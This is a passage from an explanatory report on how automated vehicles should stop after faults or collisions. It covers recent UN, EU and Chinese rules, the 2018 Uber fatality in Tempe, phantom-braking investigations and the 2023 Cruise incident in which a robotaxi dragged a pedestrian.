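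*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for automated parking in March 2026. Unlike the ISO standard, these rules name some triggers. The car must go directly to an MRC if it recognises damage or misuse. It may continue at once if a brief positioning error makes it appear to have left its ODD and it then confirms that it has not. Such rules are easier to write for car parks, where these vehicles drive at no more than 30 km/h and a sudden stop is unlikely to cause a serious crash.

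### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

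UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The legal process for Regulation No. 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

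Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor how the vehicles perform on the road. They will also have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This helps explain why the rules do not specify where a vehicle should stop.

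The new rules also replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which keeps the abbreviation MRC. During the final drafting in spring 2026, GlobalAutoRegs recorded a change in one table from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Minimal" suggests the least risky state available, while "mitigated" means only that the car has reduced the risk. The newer word fits the existing definitions better, since ISO and the European Union already defined the MRC as a state that reduces the risk of a crash. It also makes an MRC harder to mistake for a safe state. But it sets a lower standard if nobody specifies how much the risk must fall.

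The regulation specifies when a car must reach an MRC but not how it should get there or where it should end up, according to the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the draft, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, but it could be in a lane, on a shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

In April 2026 the drafters recommended leaving out an earlier explanation of these end states, because they had not fully explored how these states should differ between cars that rely on a person as fallback and cars that do not. In September, Canada proposed putting examples into the global regulation itself, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The proposal lists stops in a lane, on a shoulder and in a parking spot, and would require the ADS to select an MRC as well as try to reach it. Choosing where to stop would become an explicit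 task for the system, but the proposal does not rank the places.

The rules do put some pressure on manufacturers to make cars stop in safer places. In April, SAE objected to draft guidance that implied a lower standard for some automated features. It proposed wording, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), to explain that every feature must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving its ODD, whether or not it relies on a person as fallback. UN News also reports that automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's. An approval authority could reasonably use that requirement to challenge a manufacturer whose cars stop in a lane when the shoulder beside it is empty.

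### Stops that nobody has to report

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must report when an ADS fails to reach an MRC that it needed to reach. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that they do not have to report a car that reaches an MRC in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place (recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The duty also does not cover conflicts with other road users that arise while the car is in an MRC.

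A July revision of the guidance did not close this gap. GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafters removed provisions about the chosen stopping place and added a criterion based on the manufacturer's own safety case. It now counts as a failure if a car does not reach a safe state in the way the safety case describes. A manufacturer whose safety case allows stopping in a lane might therefore have nothing to report when its cars do so. The drafters agreed to return later to cases in which the stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the car moved away.

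The latest version of the guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs is a draft dated 13 November 2026, which the forum could adopt in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Adopting it would not require manufacturers to report stops in unsafe places, because the guidance explains the regulation without adding obligations. Only an amendment to the regulation could impose that requirement.

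Serious crashes are a partial exception. The regulation has separate reporting thresholds linked to the event data recorder, which stores information about a crash. A hard enough collision with a stopped car should therefore still be reported to an authority. But a stop that blocks a fast lane for 40 minutes without causing a collision might not be, and authorities need a count of such stops to estimate how dangerous they are.

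Changes may take some time, because a working group on the second phase of the rules is due to first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. In November, China joined Australia, Canada and others in a proposal to authorise amendments to both sets of rules, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

### Should there be a minimum standard for stopping places?

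Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, criticised the vagueness of the MRC in an article published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022). Under SAE's J3016, the MRC at levels 4 and 5 varies with the failure, the ODD and the conditions at the time. This flexibility causes a problem for the levels, because a level 4 system has to reach an MRC without human help. If any stationary position can count, a system that always brakes to a halt in its lane could qualify as level 4, even on a fast road with a wide shoulder.

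Smith proposed a hierarchy of possible stopping places. His examples range from stopping in place or in an active lane, through a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder and a car park, to the front of a hospital emergency department. The emergency department would suit a passenger who had fallen ill, for whom an otherwise safe shoulder could be a bad place to wait.

He also proposed that J3016 define an "attainable MRC" and an "expected MRC". As the names suggest, the first is what a car can manage in its present state, and the second is what people should be able to expect of the system. A broken driveshaft or a blocked road can leave even a well-designed car stuck in its lane. That stop may be the best attainable, but it need not lower the standard for cars that can still reach the shoulder. A regulator could set a minimum for the expected MRC and ask manufacturers to explain each stop that falls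 below it.

The best argument for leaving the end state open is that a fixed rule could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. A car with failing brakes might have to cross two lanes of traffic to reach the shoulder. Some roads have no shoulder, and BSI notes that the form of an MRC depends heavily on the ODD. The UN working group is also instructed to write performance-based rules that do not favour a particular technology, and a list of required places may not fit that aim well.

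China's new mandatory standard ranks stopping places but allows exceptions. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* reports that the government published GB 44721-2026 in July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a level 3 car whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes and must aim for a safe stop at the roadside that does not obstruct traffic. It may stop in its current lane if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe. A level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

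The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. Much will depend on which failures count as severe, because a manufacturer could defeat the standard's purpose by classifying most faults that way. Even so, ranking the stopping places and allowing stated exceptions seems better than accepting them all equally. It lets a badly damaged car stop in its lane but makes the manufacturer justify the same stop by a car that could have gone further.

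### When a better place is worth the drive

The choice also depends on how far away the better stopping place is. The car may need only to change lanes if the road has a continuous shoulder, but it may have to drive some distance if the road has separate emergency refuges. If refuges are evenly spaced and the fault occurs at a random point, the chance of reaching one is the distance the car can still drive divided by the spacing, up to 100%.

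| Distance the car can still drive | Refuge every 500 m | Refuge every 1,000 m | Refuge every 1,600 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 40% | 20% | 13% |
| 500 m | 100% | 50% | 31% |
| 1,000 m | 100% | 100% | 63% |

These figures apply only if the refuge is free and the car can get into the correct lane in time. Building more refuges can improve stopping places as much as improving the car. A car that can drive another 500 metres will usually fail to reach a refuge if they are 1,600 metres apart, but will always reach one if they are 500 metres apart.

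Trying to reach a safer stopping place can be worthwhile even when the car is unlikely to get there. In the earlier invented example, a car has one failed forward sensor, and driving adds 10 units of harm per kilometre. If rescue takes ten minutes, stopping in the lane causes 190 units in total and stopping on the shoulder causes 25. Suppose the nearest refuge is 1.6 kilometres away and waiting there is as safe as waiting on the shoulder. Driving there adds at most 16 units, and waiting there instead of in the lane avoids 165. The car should therefore try if its chance of arriving is above about 10%, as long as breaking down on the way would be no worse than stopping where it is.

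A more serious fault reverses this. If every forward sensor fails, driving in the same example adds 500 units per kilometre. The trip to the refuge would add 800 units to save 165, so the car should stop in its lane even if it were certain to arrive. This is the reason for an exception for severe failures, but the exception should probably be narrow, because a car with a moderate fault can accept considerable uncertainty about reaching a refuge before stopping in its lane becomes the better choice.

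Applying this to real roads would require measured risks instead of these invented ones. The English motorway figures support the general preference for leaving the traffic lanes, but hard shoulders are dangerous too, so a car that reaches one should still seek help or a safer place. The figures come mainly from ordinary cars, whose occupants may get out and stand behind a barrier. An empty driverless car has no occupants at risk while it waits, but it also has nobody to set out a warning or tell the police what has happened.

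### How a stop ends

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for an MRM, and how the MRM should end depends on the reason. Flash ice may melt and a radio link may return on their own, but a software error may need a restart and a broken sensor may need a tow truck. A car that always waits for a technician could block a road long after the problem has gone. But if it sets off again too early, it could meet the same problem in a worse place.

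ISO does not allow an ADS to return to normal operation automatically once an MRM starts. A car that has only paused within its ODD can continue by itself, so it matters whether a stop is classified as an MRM or a temporary halt. A manufacturer that classified more stops as temporary halts would get its cars moving sooner, but it would remove a check on whether they should be moving.

The rules for leaving a minimal risk condition (MRC) are stricter in some settings than in others. The European Union's general rules require only confirmation that the cause of the stop has gone. The European Commission's parking rules provide for a person to switch the car to manual mode and drive it away. China's standard lets a level 3 system reactivate only after someone restarts the car's powertrain. Restarting gives the driver a clear moment to take responsibility, but it does not show that the fault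 has been repaired.

Even when the cause of the stop is known to have gone, the car still has to find a gap in traffic. An operator who approves the restart therefore needs a good enough view of the road behind, as well as a report on the car's health. Given the risks of moving off that Kröger and Brettin describe, the operator should also check the route to the next safe place before the car moves.

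The UN rules leave much of this open. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on unresolved questions about the MRC, including what must happen after a car reaches one and whether it should deactivate the automated feature. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper considers MRCs caused by collisions, faults, leaving the ODD, failed handovers and remote termination, in which someone remotely disables the system until they lift the restriction. A single rule for restarting would suit these cases badly. After a collision, someone may need to check under the car for an injured person, while after a failed handover the main need is an alert driver.

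### Limiting remote driving to places where the car can stop

In another paper, the United Kingdom distinguished remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person performs the driving task remotely. It suggested possible new requirements for what an ADS should do when expected remote support does not arrive. The distinction matters because the ADS can still drive a car that loses its remote assistant, while a car that loses its remote driver may have only a simple automatic stop.

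The European Union avoids this problem for the fully automated vehicles it regulates by barring the remote operator from driving them. For vehicles that do rely on remote drivers, Brettin, Salem and colleagues proposed in 2026 that they be restricted to places where they could perform an adequate MRM alone after losing the connection. An operator could combine this proposal with ISO's types of stop to map where each vehicle can drive. A vehicle that can only make a straight stop would have to avoid fast bends. One that can stay in its lane could use those bends, but might still have to avoid motorways where an in-lane stop would be too dangerous. A vehicle that can find and reach a shoulder by itself could use more of the road network.

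The map would also have to account for traffic. In Brettin and colleagues' earlier simulation, braking half as hard made rear-end collisions much rarer. But from 50 km/h it also roughly doubles the stopping distance, from about 28 metres to 57, so the vehicle needs more clear road ahead. A street that is suitable at midday may therefore be unsuitable in the evening rush hour, when cars follow more closely and there is less clear road ahead.

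## Missed stops and needless braking: the 2018 Tempe crash and its opposite

A car can use a safe stopping place only if it recognises that it has to stop. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

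Uber had fitted its own experimental automated driving system to a Volvo XC90 and put a human operator in the driving seat to monitor it. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. The woman was crossing well away from any crosswalk, and tests later found drugs in her blood that can impair judgement.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
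|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the way |
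| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator turns the wheel, which switches off the ADS |

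Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not tell which way the object was moving. After each switch, it treated the woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to calculate a direction, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

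These errors used up 4.4 seconds. Going by the logged speeds, the car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle. If the software had also predicted that she would keep crossing, it could have stopped the car in time by braking at about 5 metres per second squared, which was within its limits.

### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, it held back the braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator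 when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there after one second, the car braked hard only when that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though braking hard could have made the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the woman. The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if it had braked immediately, within Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the braking force could build up only slowly. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and let the braking force build up four times as fast. With those settings, the same calculation gives an impact speed of just over 20 mph, which is much more survivable.

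The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, since experimental software makes mistakes. But it objected to combining the delay with a policy of not braking to reduce a crash's severity, when there was little else to protect people if the software failed.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

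The real result might have been worse, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the speed at which the pedestrian function was supposed to stop working. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

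### Relying on the operator

That left the operator as the main safeguard. She looked down at the centre console about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond, and she braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

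The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time. Drivers in the experiments on motorway handovers needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, so an attentive operator would have had a good chance of preventing the crash but could still have failed.

The investigators gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributing. The one-second delay depended on the operator's attention, and Uber could have foreseen her lapse. People are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and she had already completed this route 73 times with the ADS driving. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the previous year. Yet it had done little to keep operators attentive. Supervisors rarely checked footage from the driver-facing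 cameras, and about five months before the crash Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

### Braking for nothing

Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. Those figures do not show how often the Uber cars had braked for no reason. When Uber later removed the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

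Better evidence comes from investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. When the agency opened an investigation into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022, it knew of three crashes and two injuries (NHTSA, 2022). By the time it closed the investigation, it had found that hard braking by Cruise cars contributed to ten crashes (NHTSA, 2024). Four of those injured a vulnerable road user, a term that covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

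Cruise recalled all 1,194 of its cars for a software update. According to its recall notice, a car might brake unexpectedly because it had wrongly predicted what a road user close behind would do, or because its sensors were less precise at short range. Braking in response to a possible collision from behind made one more likely. The car could also brake for a nonexistent hazard ahead. Cruise gave NHTSA data showing that hard braking decreased after the update. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Closes Safety Investigation of Cruise Robotaxis* reports that General Motors then decided to close the business, so there will be no long record of how well the update worked.

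Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. NHTSA (2025) linked its cars' hard braking to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users. Zoox said in its recall notice that the software might have "reacted over-cautiously".

Driver-assistance systems, which leave a person in charge, have produced many more reports. After Tesla owners complained of "phantom braking", the agency investigated 695,000 cars for more than four years. NHTSA (2026) found no crashes and closed the case in June without a recall, but noted that this was not a finding that the cars had no defect. After Tesla updated the software in early 2022, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

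Two investigations of Hondas concern automatic emergency braking. Carrier Management (2024) gives the total number of complaints for the larger one. In the same article, NHTSA notes that Honda blamed some complaints on customers' poor understanding of the system. The figures for the smaller investigation come from NHTSA. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a page on a car-complaints website, listed that case as pending in December 2025.

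| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports or events | Crashes | Incidents with injury | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis | 1,194 | 7,632 | 10 | 4 | Recall; closed August 2024 |
| Zoox robotaxis | 258 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Recall; closed March 2025 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed without recall, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Upgraded to engineering analysis, April 2024 |
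| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 3 | Upgraded to engineering analysis, January 2025; no recall by December 2025 |

NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall. Readers cannot calculate a crash rate for needless braking from the table. The Cruise total counts all hard braking by the software, justified or not. The Honda figures come from reports that may relate to the fault, and owners who crashed are more likely to complain. The larger Honda case has more incidents with injuries than crashes, which suggests that the braking itself hurt some people.

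The contrast with Tesla probably has a lot to do with how long the cars braked. The Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds takes braking about as hard as that in Brettin and colleagues' simulation, where cars often hit the one in front. But the simulated car braked to a standstill, and none of the Teslas did. Their drivers usually pressed the accelerator, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

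### Why an accurate detector can stop mostly for nothing

Because sensor readings are uncertain, braking software estimates how likely it is that something is in the way and brakes when the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real hazards but also makes the car brake for more shadows and plastic bags. Waiting to see whether a hazard persists, as Uber's software did, also filters out false alarms, but at 43 mph the car travels about 19 metres during each second of waiting. Better sensors and software can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, but a company still has to choose a threshold for the cars it has.

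The choice is difficult because real emergencies are rare. In the invented example below, a fleet encounters a million ambiguous scenes, such as an object close to a car's path, and only 100 of them require hard braking.

| Invented figures, per million doubtful scenes | Low threshold | Medium threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real hazards detected | 99% | 90% | 70% |
| Share of harmless scenes mistaken for hazards | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
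| Justified stops | 99 | 90 | 70 |
| Needless stops | 9,999 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hazards missed | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| **Share of stops that are needless** | **99%** | **92%** | **59%** |

With the low threshold, the detector correctly classifies 99% of hazards and 99% of harmless scenes, yet 99% of its stops are needless. Harmless scenes are so common that the 1% it gets wrong cause far more stops than the real hazards do.

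The low threshold may still be the best choice. Compared with the medium one, it prevents nine missed hazards but causes about 9,000 more needless stops, so it is better if a missed hazard does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop. That seems likely when a child is in the road and the street behind is empty, but it is less obvious when the hazard is a cardboard box and a motorcyclist is close behind.

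The same comparison applies to each decision to brake. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, *M* is the harm that braking would prevent if it is, and *F* is the harm from braking for nothing, the car should brake when

*p × M > (1 − p) × F*, or equivalently *p > F / (F + M)*

If *M* is 1,000 times *F*, the car should brake even if there is only a 0.1% chance that the hazard is real. *F* depends on who is behind the car and how close they are, so a single fixed threshold will be too cautious in some traffic and not cautious enough in other traffic.

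The car can also brake gently while it checks, which is much less likely to cause a collision from behind than hard braking. During the delay in Tempe, the car slowed by only 2.7 mph, and that was for a planned turn. Moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared would have cut its speed by almost 7 mph and done little harm if the alarm had been false. That would not have prevented the crash, but braking gently at the first sign of doubt gains more time when the car detects the hazard earlier.

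### Collisions from behind

Rear-end crashes are the most visible harm from needless braking, but they also often happen when nobody has braked needlessly. Raw counts are hard to interpret because American robotaxi companies report even very light contact. Waymo, the largest of them, says that 41% of its reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that only 22% of 736 crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough to report to the police. Human drivers often leave minor bumps unreported, so a fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers has to exclude those bumps.

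Waymo's own comparison does this by counting crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had an estimated 57 front-to-rear crashes of this kind, against 34 for Waymo, a 41% reduction. At intersections the reduction was 95%, from 241 to 12. Front-to-rear crashes make up 43% of all Waymo's airbag crashes, against 13% of those expected from human drivers, mainly because Waymo has so few crashes of other kinds. Waymo reported about 221 million driverless miles by March 2026, which is enough to make the larger differences convincing, though the company chose the methods and published the results itself.

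Waymo's front-to-rear total includes both crashes in which its car was hit from behind and crashes in which it hit the vehicle in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) counts the two separately, using federal crash reports from several companies and leaving out minor collisions. For every 100 rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car, there were about 12 in which the automated car hit the vehicle in front. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every rear-end crash has one vehicle in each role. The 95% confidence interval for the automated cars runs from 5 to 23, so the difference is large even at the upper end.

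The two sources together give a rough idea of whether other drivers hit robotaxis unusually often. If Waymo's 34 crashes split in the same proportion, other vehicles hit its cars about 30 times and its cars hit others about four times. Human drivers would be expected to have 57 crashes and to be hit from behind in half of them, or about 28. On this estimate, robotaxis are much better than human drivers at avoiding the car in front, and other drivers run into them about as often as into anyone else. The numbers are small and the two sources define serious crashes differently, so the estimate could miss a moderate increase or decrease.

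*Where ADS Crashes Differ* also compared how often automated and human-driven vehicles were stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was stationary 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. The pattern was reversed in other types of crash. In same-direction sideswipes, for example, the automated vehicle was stationary in 65% of cases and the human-driven one in 6%.

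The study's method assumes that other drivers hit a car in proportion to how much it drives, which would be wrong if abrupt braking attracted extra collisions. The study found no sign of this bias in the rear-end figures, since automated vehicles were not stationary unusually often when hit. This is weak evidence against the bias, because a driver following closely may hit a braking car before it has stopped. The automated cars were moving more often at impact, in 48% of cases against 35%, which is compatible with abrupt braking but also with ordinary slow traffic.

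A crash that follows hard braking may not be the robotaxi's fault. The car may have stopped for a red light or a child, and the driver behind may have been following too closely or looking at a phone. But a driver who was following too closely can be legally at fault in a crash that smoother braking would have prevented. To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know how hard the car braked in the seconds before impact, what it was braking for and how much room the vehicle behind had left. NHTSA had access to such company data when it investigated Cruise and Zoox, but the public crash totals do not include it.

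## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then set off again to clear the lane while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was injured but survived, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

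Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and released together (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent produced a technical analysis, which is partly redacted. Koopman (2024) merged the two timelines into one in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

### From the first impact to the final stop

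The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan beside it on the left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. The woman walked onto the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and fled.

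| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman steps onto the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Robotaxi hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
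| 1.78 | 0 | Robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Moving off | Pull-over begins, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Up to 7.7 during the pull-over | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | Moving | Software detects a wheel problem and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Robotaxi stops for good |

The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely only by starting to brake as soon as she landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. A human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, noting that the robotaxi sped up the whole time she was crossing its lane because it predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Nearly five seconds before the impact, it had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but its software checked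 only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route.

The robotaxi caused the dragging, whoever was to blame for the first two impacts. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed hitting something and not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### Why the car set off again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose a manoeuvre to match. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car was hit. After a severe collision, the car was meant to make an emergency stop and stay put. After a milder one, it was meant to make an "outermost lane stop", a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) that took it to the edge of the road, away from moving traffic.

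The software located the impact using the positions of objects it had been tracking just before. The woman was lying face down in front of the car, too low and too close for most of the lidar to detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Exponent identified this error as the root cause of the pull-over.

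A map error contributed to the pull-over. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it had met the requirement for an outermost lane stop before it moved. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software tried to reach a place where the car already was. The pull-over injured the woman further and had almost no benefit.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so it involved the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

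The software had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference to its response, because after a collision it treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible person. Cruise's rules therefore allowed the car to drive on after hitting a possible person if it rated the impact as mild enough. Presumably the engineers expected somebody struck by the side of a car to fall clear of it. That is often true, but it made the woman's safety depend on a guess about her position when the sensors were least able to check it.

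### The evidence the software did not use

A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but did not classify or track them.

There was also evidence from the wheels. Running over her triggered the anti-lock brakes a quarter of a second after the impact, well before the car set off again. Two seconds into the pull-over, the traction control reacted to a spinning wheel. A pothole or a wet road can cause both signals, so neither proves that somebody is under a car. But these came just after a collision, and the car had tracked a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds before losing her a few feet away. Koopman argues that this history alone was reason for the car to stay still until a remote operator had checked.

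A safeguard meant for vehicle faults ended the dragging. The woman's legs held back the left rear wheel, so it rotated out of step with the others. The software classified this as a fault in the car and ordered a stop, still without recognising that anyone was there. According to Quinn Emanuel, the robotaxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) in search of a place to pull over. The stop limited the harm from a manoeuvre that the software had begun without allowing enough for uncertainty about the person it had hit.

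### Clearing the lane or staying put

Stopping in traffic carries general risks, and Cruise had also been criticized in San Francisco because its cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the lane quickly.

After a collision, though, someone may be under the car, and moving it could injure them further. The earlier comparison of stopping places left out this risk, which can usually be ignored when a car has only a failed sensor.

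The invented motorway figures used earlier show roughly how small that chance must be before the car should move. Waiting in a live lane carried a risk of 15 units per minute, where one unit is a one-in-a-million chance of a death or serious injury. A two-minute wait for a remote check therefore carries a risk of 30 units. Suppose driving off with somebody underneath has a 50% chance of killing or seriously injuring a person who would otherwise have escaped both, which is 500,000 units. The car should then wait if the chance that somebody is underneath is above about one in 17,000. Even if the check took 40 minutes, the car should wait if that chance were above about one in 800.

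On these figures, a car that may have hit a pedestrian and cannot locate them should stay where it is, even on a motorway. A car bumped from behind by another vehicle could reasonably pull over if every nearby pedestrian is in clear view. The San Francisco street had a 25 mph limit, so waiting there was probably safer than on a motorway, and the case for staying put was even stronger.

Koopman similarly recommends that the car should know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. In San Francisco the wait could have been very short, because Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

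A human check might still have failed. Cruise employees wrote in notes the next morning that the remote assistants had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which pulling over was a permitted response. An operator who thought the crash was minor might have approved pulling over. The check would have to include a specific question, such as whether anyone could be under the car, and a camera view good enough to answer it.

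Keeping the car still after it had stopped also helped the rescue. Firefighters told the remote assistants several times not to move it, and used heavy rescue tools to lift it off the pedestrian.

### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, covered all 950 of the company's driverless systems. The report described the defect as pulling over when the car should stay still, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision-detection software and said that an updated car would have stayed still on 2 October.

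The recall report does not describe the new rule for other collisions, and the rule's drawbacks depend on how Cruise made the change. If engineers only made the software better at locating a person on the ground in front of the car, the cars would still clear the lane after most other collisions, but they would rely on sensors that work poorly close to the car and underneath it. A broader rule would keep the car still whenever it might have hit a person and could not find them. This would also protect people in situations the engineers had not foreseen, but more cars would stay stopped in traffic after hitting a traffic cone or a bin. Those extra stops would do little harm if a remote assistant were on the line within seconds, but much more if the radio link were down and the car had to block the lane until someone arrived in person.

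### How much one crash can prove

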